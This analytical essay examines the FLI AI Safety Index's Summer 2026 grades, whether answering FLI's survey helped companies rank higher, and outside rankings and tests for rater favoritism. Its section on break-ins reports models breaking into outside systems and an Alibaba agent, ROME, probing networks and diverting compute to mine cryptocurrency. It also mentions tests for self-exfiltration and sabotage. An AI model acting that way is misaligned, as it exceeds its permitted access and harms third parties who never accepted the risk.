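Meta's grade fell in Current Harms. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The lack of any benchmark results for Muse Spark may also have lowered the grade. Meta's new willingness to publish and cooperate did not raise its grades in every category.

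The survey could have helped Meta most in Information Sharing, where answering it is itself an indicator, and in Governance and Accountability, where companies can use it to describe unpublished whistleblowing rules. Judging by the letter grades, Meta's gains in those two domains added about 0.15 points to its overall score. Without them it would have scored about 1.17, still ahead of Z.ai's 0.88, so Meta did not need the survey to finish fourth.

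The most alarming new evidence about xAI probably had little effect on its grade. In early 2026 its Grok chatbot produced millions of sexualized images in under two weeks. Researchers estimated that about 23,000 of them depicted children. But xAI already had an F, the lowest possible grade, in Current Harms. The average behind that F could still fall toward zero, but this would have lowered xAI's overall score by at most 0.12 points.

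xAI also had not updated its safety framework since August 2025, before the winter edition, yet its grade in this domain fell from a D+ to a D. A grade can evidently move one step without any revision to the document, which is a reason not to read too much into Anthropic's one-step rise in the same domain.

About three-quarters of xAI's decline in letter grades came from Governance and Accountability and from Information Sharing. These are the domains in which the survey could have helped Meta, which suggests, but does not prove, that xAI's grades fell because it stopped answering the survey.

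DeepSeek's grades are evidence against that explanation. DeepSeek answered neither survey, yet its letter grades in the same two domains fell by the same amounts as xAI's. Z.ai answered both times and also went from a D to an F in Governance and Accountability. Reviewers seem to have become harsher toward companies that had little to show in these domains, whether or not those companies answered the survey.

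A change in the panel may have contributed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, left after the winter edition, and Trager joined. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with no published policy and no reported retaliation. If some reviewers graded such companies as neutral and others graded them as failing, a different mix of reviewers could lower several companies' grades even if none of them behaved worse.

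### The survey and the first five places

In both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey took the first five places. FLI's records show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered in the winter, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. In the summer, Meta replaced xAI both among the companies that answered and in the top five. Cumming lists all eight companies as "participating" in the winter edition, but this can only mean that FLI graded them.

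If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance that five respondents would fill the first five of nine places would be 1 in 126. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but at least three others would produce the same pattern. FLI may give higher grades to companies that answer, either for answering or because the answers supply evidence. Companies with large safety teams may both do more safety work and have someone available to complete a 35-question survey. Or companies that expect a bad grade may see little point in answering.

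The first edition, published in December 2024, doesn't fit this pattern. Anthropic came first without answering, while the only two companies that answered, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), finished fifth and fourth out of six.

Changes in participation provide another rough check. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both received credit in Winter 2025 for completing the survey, but Anthropic's score rose by 0.03 points from the previous edition and Google DeepMind's by 0.32. A fixed reward for cooperation would not have produced such different results, though Anthropic may have gained less because it had already published more of what the survey asked for.

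The three Chinese developers provide a baseline for the next edition because none of them changed its participation in the survey. Their scores fell by an average of 0.30 points between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. The score of xAI, which stopped answering the survey, fell by 0.22 points more than that average, while the change in Meta's score, which started answering, was 0.52 points better than the average. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if answering helped, but they also reflect Meta's new tests and framework and xAI's scandal, so they don't isolate the effect of answering.

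Z.ai's experience also shows that cooperation can hurt a company's grade. In the winter it was praised for letting outside evaluators publish their findings uncensored. In the summer it told FLI that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its model, and its Risk Assessment grade fell from a D+ to an F. Reviewers would have been less certain if Z.ai had stayed silent, although DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud said nothing and also received an F.

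According to Cumming, Z.ai's chief executive signed FLI's Superintelligence Statement in late 2025. Z.ai's overall score then dropped from 1.12 to 0.88. If reviewers rewarded companies for sharing FLI's beliefs or helping with its work, Z.ai should have benefited.

### Break-ins disclosed after the grading

After FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's disclosures included the four incidents that METR agreed to investigate in September. FLI has not published a later edition, so its reviewers have not yet graded the companies on any of the break-ins.

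The companies that made these disclosures hold the top four places in the Index. A skeptic could conclude that good grades are a poor guide to whether a company can control its models. A less damaging explanation is that developers with the most capable models have more opportunity for this kind of accident, and companies that publish more are more likely to report one. DeepSeek's lack of a comparable disclosure does not prove that its models have behaved better.

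The incidents do show a limit of the Risk Assessment grades. Reviewers reward companies for running serious tests and reporting the results, but they cannot check whether the conclusions will hold. For example, the Future of Life Institute's sheets record that OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.5 was capable of the long-range autonomy needed to sabotage internal research or copy itself out of the company's systems. The sheets also show that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in its separate compliance framework. Reviewers in the next edition will have reason to ask whether those tests and thresholds covered the right dangers.

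The reviewers have already dealt with one related case. During training, an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected the activity before its researchers did. Alibaba described the episode in a research paper, and the reviewers judged that the company had "properly addressed" the problem. If they apply the same approach to the American companies, prompt disclosure and repair will reduce the penalty. However, breaking into another organization's systems is more serious because the victims never agreed to bear the risk.

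The break-ins are unlikely to move Anthropic out of first place through Current Harms alone. For OpenAI to overtake it that way, Anthropic's grade in the domain would have to fall by almost 2.3 points while OpenAI's stayed the same, and OpenAI has had incidents of its own that could lower its grade. The penalties would be more informative than the ranking. If Anthropic lost much less than Google DeepMind or Meta for a similar failure and response, its defenders would find the difference harder to explain than the one over the pause commitment, where each company had rewritten a different document.

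## How raters outside the AI safety community rank the same developers

If money, friendship or shared beliefs explain why Anthropic ranks first, raters without those ties should rank the developers differently. Three outside comparisons partly test this: a Stanford University index of corporate transparency, an academic study of companies' promises to the White House, and a commercial index of how models respond to harmful requests. None measures exactly what the FLI Index does, so a different ranking would not necessarily indicate bias on either side.

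### Why agreement among the three scorecards is weak confirmation

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch can't provide this check, even though SaferAI also ranks Anthropic first. Suppose that the score a rater *r* gives a developer has three parts:

S_r = Q + B + E_r

Q is the score the developer's conduct deserves, B is any bias for or against the developer that all raters in the community share, and E_r is the rater's own error. Averaging scores from more raters in the same community cancels out their individual errors but does not change B. Agreement among these raters therefore suggests that E_r is small but gives no information about B.

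The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reuses material from both of the other raters, so it may repeat their errors. If AI Lab Watch had overlooked one company's papers and FLI's staff hadn't noticed when they updated the record, that company would have lost credit on both scorecards. Readers might then take the second low score as confirmation of the first, although only one person had looked for the papers.

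Raters outside the AI safety community have different biases from raters inside it. If both groups rank the developers in roughly the same order, favoritism toward developers close to the community probably doesn't determine that order, unless the outsiders' biases happen to favor the same developers.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023, with researchers from Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many tasks. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team said it aimed to bring evidence to a muddled debate and encourage developers to share more information.

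Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) involves people with different interests from FLI's panel. It lists five advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political philosopher Danielle Allen and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a book on AI "snake oil." None of the five is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. The center's one connection to the FLI Index is that it runs two of the benchmarks FLI uses for Current Harms. But FLI doesn't use the transparency scores, and the Stanford team works from companies' own disclosures. The team's funding is harder to establish than its affiliations, so it could still share a donor with the safety community.

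*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labor and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern its distribution and use. Two members of the research team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The team then let the companies respond, which raised scores by an average of 9.71 points.

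Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own disclosure reports. The team compiled reports from public documents for Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, which did not write their own. It searched with the help of an AI agent built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, which might raise suspicions of bias. But team members checked everything the agent found, and it also searched for xAI and Mistral, which finished near the bottom. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher on average, so Anthropic may well have lost points by not writing one.

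The study also had a tie to a developer, because Klyman, who contributed to it, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this, states that the team had already finalized the scores, and names the colleague who reviewed his contributions.

IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. None of these three appears in the FLI Index. The other developers were Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). One passage of the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but the published average of 40.69 matches only the scores of 46 and 31.

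The table shows the eight developers that both FLI and Stanford have graded. The last two columns give numbers of indicators, converted back from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published for parts of the index.

| Developer | FLI score, Summer 2026 | Stanford total (of 100) | Data and computing (of 26) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 3 | 7 |
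| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 1 | 7 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 41 | 5 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 7 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic ranks first among these eight developers in Stanford's index, and Stanford has no obvious reason to favor it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 34% of the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight scores in Stanford's index, compared with 16% in the FLI Index.

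The last two columns show how much the rankings depend on the choice of indicators. On data and computing, which the FLI Index hardly covers, Meta and DeepSeek lead and Anthropic is fifth. On risks and mitigations, the part closest to FLI's concerns, Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first, well ahead of everyone else. A critic could cite the first result to support the belief account, since Anthropic does worse when a rater's questions are further from catastrophic risk. But the second result is hard to explain by favoritism, because the Stanford team put the same two companies on top when it asked about safety.

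Anthropic's 11-point lead over OpenAI came from disclosing more about training data, access for researchers, how people use its models, and its rules for users. The two companies tied on risks and mitigations. OpenAI satisfied only two indicators that Anthropic did not, one on bug bounties and one on deleting users' data. These results support FLI's judgment that Anthropic is unusually open compared with its closest rivals, but they don't show whether FLI's reviewers exaggerated the difference.

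Stanford's index does not measure whether a company is careful. A developer earns a point for releasing its model's weights whether or not it first tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and another for publishing risk thresholds even if they are lax. DeepSeek ranks higher with Stanford (fourth of the eight) than with FLI (seventh) largely because it discloses a lot about its model and the computing power behind it. That disclosure is compatible with its F from FLI in Risk Assessment.

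### Stanford's 2023 ranking and EleutherAI's criticism

In the first edition of Stanford's ranking, in 2023, Meta came first among ten companies, and Anthropic scored near the average of 37. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. By 2025, among the six companies that Stanford scored in every edition, Meta had fallen from first to last and Anthropic had risen from fourth to second.

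This reversal partly reflects what the developers did. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The team also rewrote the questions, keeping only nine indicators unchanged and adding 55 new ones. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's score fell by five points, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29, so Anthropic rose in the ranking partly because its competitors' scores fell further.

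In October 2023, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, published a long criticism of the 2023 edition, alleging bias, this time in favor of companies that sell access to closed models. Its four authors argued that the Stanford team had measured how thoroughly companies document a commercial product and called the result transparency. Nathan Lambert, one of the four, instead defined transparency as "openness in good faith" when he introduced the piece (Lambert, 2023).

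The critics objected that access to a model's weights and training data, which they considered fundamental, was worth only 3 points out of 100. They also found that more than ten indicators made little sense for a research model that anyone can download, such as how many people it affects or how a developer justifies enforcement actions against users. GPT-4 scored 48, though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. BLOOM-Z, an open research model, lost points for information its makers had published, and the critics calculated that it deserved 85.

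They also had a stake in the result. They acknowledged that all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it. As with Tallinn's shares, this is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the Stanford team replied that developers who release a model's weights can score on six indicators. EleutherAI found that GPT-4, a closed model, had received five of those six points. The Stanford team also said it would give credit to any developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might later suspect.

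Later changes to the index address several of the complaints, whether or not EleutherAI prompted them. The 2025 edition covers only companies, so research collaborations are no longer scored by standards meant for vendors. A developer that doesn't have its energy use figure can still earn the point by explaining this and naming the cloud provider that does. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the developer releases the code and prompts. Wan and colleagues also report how much the scores changed after companies responded, as the critics had asked.

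So far, the results count against EleutherAI's prediction that the index would become a "pay-to-win game" in which large companies would hire staff to write documents that satisfied the checklist. Size alone clearly did not guarantee a high score in 2025, when two fairly small companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, beat Google, Amazon and Meta by at least 25 points. IBM's win is more consistent with the prediction.

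If the Stanford index undervalues openness, Anthropic benefits, because it keeps its weights closed. But the undervaluation would have to be severe to change Anthropic's rank among the eight developers, since DeepSeek would tie with Anthropic only if the indicator for open weights counted for 15 points instead of one. The Stanford team also found that open developers outscored closed ones on average in all three editions, and EleutherAI conceded that this was true of the first.

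In this episode, a rater from outside the safety community faced much the same complaint as Mistral's objection that FLI penalizes open models. This suggests that any checklist of corporate documents will favor companies that run a service over those that release models for others to run.

### A rank correlation for eight developers

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It equals 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation starts by ranking the eight shared developers from 1 to 8 on each index and taking the difference *d* between each developer's two ranks.

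| Developer | FLI rank | Stanford rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With *n* = 8 developers, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108/504 ≈ 0.79

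This is fairly strong agreement. If the two rankings were unrelated, a coefficient this high would occur only once or twice in a hundred tries. FLI's ranking is therefore unlikely to reflect only the safety community's own preferences.

The figure is very imprecise, though. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, or from slight to near-perfect agreement. Leaving out only DeepSeek would raise the coefficient to 0.93, and leaving out only Anthropic would lower it to 0.68.

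Nearly all the agreement comes from both indexes putting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five. Among those five, the coefficient is only 0.2. The calculation therefore supports the division between the top three and the rest, but offers almost no support for FLI's order among the lower five, where critics suspect that raters are too hard on outsiders.

The dates don't match well either. The Stanford team chose each company's flagship model as of May 2025, a year before FLI collected its evidence for Summer 2026. FLI's Winter 2025 edition is closer in time and shares seven developers with Stanford's index. The coefficient for those seven is 0.71. It isn't higher mainly because FLI ranked xAI fourth overall in that edition, while Stanford ranked it last.

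A rank correlation would also miss favoritism of a realistic size. Suppose FLI's reviewers had given Anthropic half a point more than it deserved. Removing that half point would drop Anthropic to 2.16, behind OpenAI, but would lower the correlation with Stanford's ranking only from 0.79 to 0.74, a difference too small to detect with eight companies. The correlation is evidence against the claim that closeness created the whole ranking, but it doesn't show whether closeness helped Anthropic reach first place.

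### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether all 16 had kept these commitments. Its criteria came from a government document, which makes them a useful contrast with the indicators FLI chose itself.

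The four researchers are from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, but the study's funding is less clear. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and looked only at what companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024. Two of them scored each company separately and initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores. The study is not independent of Stanford's transparency index, because Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the method is modeled on the index.

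OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta and Amazon tied at 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53%. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appear in the FLI Index, and four companies are too few for a useful correlation. The study doesn't cover xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, since none of them had signed.

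The study gives critics of FLI some support. FLI's first Index, published in the month the study's evidence ends, put Anthropic 0.81 points ahead of OpenAI. Wang and colleagues found the two companies practically level, with OpenAI satisfying 25 indicators and Anthropic 24. That gap is negligible because the two scorers had initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. Anthropic also received four of its points automatically, for watermarking audio and images, because its models produce only text.

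The contrast may come from differences in method rather than favoritism. A yes-or-no indicator gives the same credit to a thorough safety test and a barely adequate one, a difference FLI's reviewers are supposed to notice. The FLI Index also covers subjects outside the commitments, such as corporate structure and plans for controlling future systems. Readers can't tell from the two sets of results whether Anthropic led FLI's ranking because its work was better or because the reviewers favored it.

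Meta's results differ even more, as it met two-thirds of the White House indicators but got an F from FLI that same month. One reason is that Meta had not yet published a safety framework, which FLI graded as a separate domain and the White House commitments did not require. Another is that Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps toward a goal even when their other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. FLI's reviewers can count such conduct against a company, but their discretion also leaves more room for favoritism than a fixed checklist does.

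Whoever writes the criteria affects who does well, even when the safety community isn't involved. The top six companies in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Stanford's team scored five of the members in its index, and all five finished in the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign, which included all six members, already had practices that suited the commitments. According to the belief account, the same thing happens at FLI.

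### Artificial Analysis and refusals

Artificial Analysis, a commercial company that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety index on December 1, 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index accompanies a list of risks for business users, which the company drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organizations. None of the nine developers in the FLI Index is among them.

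Raters outside the AI safety community can still have close ties to the companies they rate. Microsoft, one of these partners, has invested heavily in OpenAI. Meta has a large stake in another partner, Scale AI, and several other partners develop models themselves.

The index combines five sets of tests. Four adapt public evaluations, and Artificial Analysis designed the fifth to test whether common tricks can get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. Its score averages how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the best score.

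Artificial Analysis restricted the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the abuse of children. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference because people disagree about the correct response. Raters' beliefs therefore have less influence on the index than on most of FLI's indicators, but the index also omits nearly everything that FLI grades. A developer's models could score very well even if the company silenced its employees, published no safety framework and had no plan for more powerful systems. The index also scores individual models, so using it to rank developers would require choosing one model to represent each company.

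Such results are therefore only weak evidence of whether FLI's overall grades are fair. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are benchmarks, and together they make up about 7% of the FLI score if reviewers weight indicators equally. Even going from an F to an A on all four would raise a company's overall score by 0.30 points. Two of FLI's four benchmarks already ranked a Chinese developer first, so an outside refusal index that ranked Anthropic lower would not be very surprising.

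Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models itself, without the extra filters a careful host might add, to reproduce what a determined user could do. An industry rater has therefore made much the same choice as FLI, which treats removable protections as weak. Open-weight developers may still consider that unfair, but they can't attribute it solely to the safety community's beliefs.

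Artificial Analysis mentions recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing their goals, but its tests measure only whether a model refuses overtly harmful requests. A model that broke into another organization's systems while carrying out a harmless task could still earn an excellent score.

### American raters and Chinese developers

Both academic teams worked in the United States, so their results are poor evidence on whether American raters misjudge Chinese companies. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker conduct an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they warn that some indicators may be based on a Western model of oversight. A Chinese company may, for example, coordinate with its government in ways that the index doesn't capture. Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, which could mean that they behave alike or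 that the indicators miss the same things at both.

A Chinese rater would be better placed to judge, but it could still belong to the AI safety community, as Concordia AI does. This Beijing organization monitors the risks of advanced models and works on the same dangers as FLI and SaferAI. If it ranked Anthropic above Chinese developers, national prejudice would become a less likely explanation for FLI's results, but shared beliefs about which risks matter would remain as likely an explanation as before.

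## How favoritism could be tested

Neither recalculating the Index by domain nor comparing it with outside rankings can show whether an extra half point for Anthropic reflects leniency or better conduct. Researchers in finance and political science have made progress on the same problem with other kinds of ratings by comparing how different raters judged the same company or country, and by observing what happened when a tie began between a rater and a company or country it rated. AI raters could use these methods too, though they have far fewer grades to analyze.

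### Moody's and its shareholders' companies

Tallinn sits on FLI's board and invested in Anthropic. Two investment firms were in a roughly similar position with Moody's, an agency that rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's became a listed company in October 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it. They also held shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. In *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017) asked whether Moody's rated those companies too favorably.

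The working paper *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015) compares Moody's ratings of 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies with the ratings that its main competitor, S&P, gave the same bonds. The researchers used S&P's ratings because they had no direct measure of the rating each bond deserved. Of these bonds, 927 came from companies that made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio. Relative to S&P's ratings, Moody's ratings were 0.467 notches higher for those 927 bonds than for the others, after adjusting for differences such as the borrower's size and debt. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BB+ to BBB-.

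FLI's grades also move in steps, each worth about a third of a point. If its whole panel favored Anthropic by 0.467 of a step in every domain, Anthropic's overall score would be about 0.16 points too high, which is less than half its lead over OpenAI. This is only a rough comparison because the two scales aren't equivalent.

When two agencies rate the same bond differently, facts about the borrower that both weighed in the same way can't explain the difference. Kedia and colleagues also examined each agency's ratings separately and found that Moody's had been lenient, rather than S&P harsh. They found a similar result when they used Fitch, the third-largest agency, as the benchmark.

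Alternatively, Moody's might simply have admired the kind of company that Berkshire and Davis liked to buy. To test this, the researchers looked at ratings from before Moody's stock market listing, when neither investor owned a stake in it as a separate company. They found favorable treatment of the two investors' large holdings only after the listing.

The researchers found no evidence that Moody's gave these companies higher ratings because it had learned more about them through its shareholders. Its higher ratings did not go with a lower estimated risk of default, and its rating changes did not move the price of insurance against default more than usual.

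Some of the favoritism was in the timing of downgrades. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's took 71 days longer, relative to S&P, for major holdings of its large shareholders than for other companies. The ratings advantage was also greater for companies in which the two investors held larger stakes, reaching 0.73 notches for the top tenth. Companies connected to shareholders who had held a large stake in Moody's for less than three years got no significant advantage.

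Moody's denied this, telling the Financial Times that such ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions." *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later preprint, estimated how the ratings of Berkshire's companies would have developed if Moody's had not gone public, and also reported lasting inflation. This supports the finding with a different method, but it concerns the same agency and shareholder. In the published article, Kedia and colleagues describe only "some weak evidence" that S&P favored companies connected to a large shareholder of its parent, McGraw-Hill.

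### ESG raters and Freedom House

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance practices. They resemble AI scorecards more than bond ratings do, because raters must decide what good conduct means and often rely on what companies disclose. In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) studied "sister firms," companies that shared a major shareholder with the rater KLD. When a change in KLD's ownership turned a company into a sister firm, KLD later raised that company's rating, but other agencies did not.

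This design addresses the objection that the company had improved. The ownership change happened at the rater, and other agencies would probably have noticed a real improvement. Sister firms that started with high ratings also later performed worse on ESG. The researchers found little sign that the shared owners had pushed these companies to behave better.

However, part of the advantage came from the shared owners passing along favorable but unimportant information, so deliberate leniency does not explain all of it. Tang and colleagues caution that they studied one agency over a fairly short period, and they do not claim to have settled which mechanism was responsible.

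Customers, as well as owners, can affect ratings. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* examined ESG scores after Moody's bought the rater Vigeo Eiris and S&P bought RobecoSAM. The acquired raters gave higher scores to companies that were already paying their new owners for credit ratings. According to a press release, *Do commercial ties influence ESG ratings?* (2024), the increase was a modest 17.16% of a standard deviation in the relative ratings.

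A tie might also improve a rater's work. *Navigating New Waters* studies Deloitte China, which rates companies' ESG performance and also audits companies. The paper suggests that an audit firm might produce more informative ratings, or might favor its audit clients to keep their business. A documented tie is therefore a good reason to test a rater for favoritism, but it doesn't show favoritism by itself.

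In a 2016 article, the political scientist Nils Steiner used a similar comparison to test whether Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries' political rights and civil liberties, rated US allies as more democratic than other indices did. He found strong evidence of this in ratings from before 1988 and weaker evidence in later ones.

If Freedom House scored US allies higher than other indices did, the gap can't be explained by those countries being more democratic, because the other indices should have reflected that too. But the gap could come from either favoritism or a definition of democracy that suited those countries. Critics of the FLI Index face the same ambiguity when another rater ranks Anthropic lower.

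### Where raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) separates differences in what ESG raters cover from differences in how they score it. It compares six raters' scores for 924 companies in 2014 and sorts the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories. Correlations between pairs of ratings averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies.

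The researchers divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in how raters scored the same subject (measurement) accounted for 56%, differences in which subjects they covered (scope) for 38%, and differences in how much each subject counted (weights) for 6%. To isolate measurement, they recalculated each pair of ratings using only the subjects both raters covered and the same weights for both. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

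Among ESG raters, at least, most of the disagreement came from how they scored the same subject. Favoritism would also appear in how AI scorecards score each subject, which suggests that changing the weights of FLI's domains is a limited check for it. Beliefs that raters share with some developers would appear mainly in which subjects a scorecard covers and how it weights them.

Shared evidence can hide disagreement over measurement. Two of the six ESG ratings, KLD and MSCI, came from the same provider and probably used mostly the same data. Measurement explained only 17% of the difference between them. SaferAI and FLI could likewise agree about a safety framework partly because they use the same evidence.

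Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, often called a halo effect. A rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after controlling for the company and the category.

A halo effect can arise even when a reviewer has no tie to the company. For example, an analyst who scores everything about a company may carry an impression from one subject to the next. FLI's reviewers can do the same, since they may grade a company in several domains. With each reviewer's individual grades, researchers could check whether those who were unusually generous to Anthropic in one domain were also unusually generous to it in the others.

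### Comparing tied and untied reviewers

The method used on Moody's suggests a direct test. Reviewers with and without ties to a developer would grade the same dossiers, the collections of evidence about each company. Call a developer "close" if the tied reviewers have links to it and "distant" if they don't. Let T be the average grade from tied reviewers and U the average from untied ones. The estimate of favoritism is then

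F = (T_close − U_close) − (T_distant − U_distant)

The grades in this example are invented:

| | Close developer | Distant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tied reviewers | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Untied reviewers | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| *Difference* | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Subtracting −0.1 from 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.4 grade points. This second subtraction accounts for some reviewers grading all companies generously. If the tied reviewers had given the distant developer 1.3, they would have been 0.3 points more generous to both companies, and the estimate would be zero.

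The effect on a published score would be smaller, because the scorecard averages all reviewers' grades. If three of seven reviewers had ties and the estimate was 0.4 points, those ties would widen the gap between the two developers by about 0.17 points.

An estimate of 0.4 would not show which group had graded correctly, because the untied reviewers might resent the close developer or know less about it. Kedia and colleagues dealt with similar doubts by adding a third agency and checking whether Moody's had better information. An AI rater could add a third group of reviewers and track whose judgments proved accurate. If the tied reviewers scored a company's security higher than the untied reviewers did, and the company then suffered fewer break-ins than the untied reviewers had expected, it would be more plausible that the tied reviewers scored it higher because they knew more.

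A harder complication is that reviewers with ties to Anthropic may also care more about catastrophic risk, and so give more credit to any company that prepares for it. They would then favor Anthropic in this comparison even if they would have given xAI the same grade for the same preparations. To separate the effect of ties from the effect of beliefs, researchers would have to compare tied and untied reviewers who had expressed similar views about AI risk beforehand, or change the company's name in the material reviewers grade while keeping the described conduct the same.

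### Hiding and swapping companies' names

The most direct way to measure favoritism as defined earlier is to change only the company's name on a dossier. In the simplest version, half the reviewers would receive the dossier with the company's name and half without it. In a stronger version, half would see one company's name on the dossier and the rest would see another's. Random assignment would keep the two groups comparable, so any consistent difference in grades would have to come from the name.

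A good test would start with the revised safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which contained similar changes but received different grades. Reviewers could grade Anthropic's framework under each company's name. If they gave it a B- as Anthropic's and a C as Google DeepMind's, they would be rewarding the name. A B- under both names would make the difference in the published grades look much more like a judgment about the documents.

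Blind grading would be difficult because specialists would recognize many of the companies. A dossier about millions of sexualized images points to xAI, and one about a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons points to Anthropic. Product names and famous documents would be just as revealing. FLI chooses reviewers for their expertise, so those best qualified to grade the evidence would also be the most likely to recognize the companies.

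A test that removes company names from dossiers will understate favoritism if some reviewers still recognize the companies. Suppose that knowing the name adds 0.4 points to a company's grade, but 70% of reviewers can identify the company without it. If those reviewers grade as if the name were there, removing it would lower the average grade by only 0.12 points. Researchers could easily miss a change that small and wrongly conclude that the panel shows no favoritism.

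After grading a company, reviewers could guess its name and say how sure they were, which would show how well the blinding had worked. Blinding would work better in some domains than others, because a whistleblowing policy or a set of risk thresholds can be rewritten in neutral language, while a lawsuit reported around the world is much harder to disguise.

An editor who deleted a notorious incident to keep a company anonymous would introduce another error. Reviewers would be grading a better record than the company's real one, so a higher grade would not show whether the name had affected the grading. Both groups of reviewers should therefore receive the same edited dossier, with the company's name restored for only one group.

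A company's name can also give reviewers legitimate information. If two developers make the same promise but one has broken several in the past, a careful reviewer would trust that one less because of its conduct. Researchers should include the relevant history in both versions of the dossier, so that the name adds as little information as possible.

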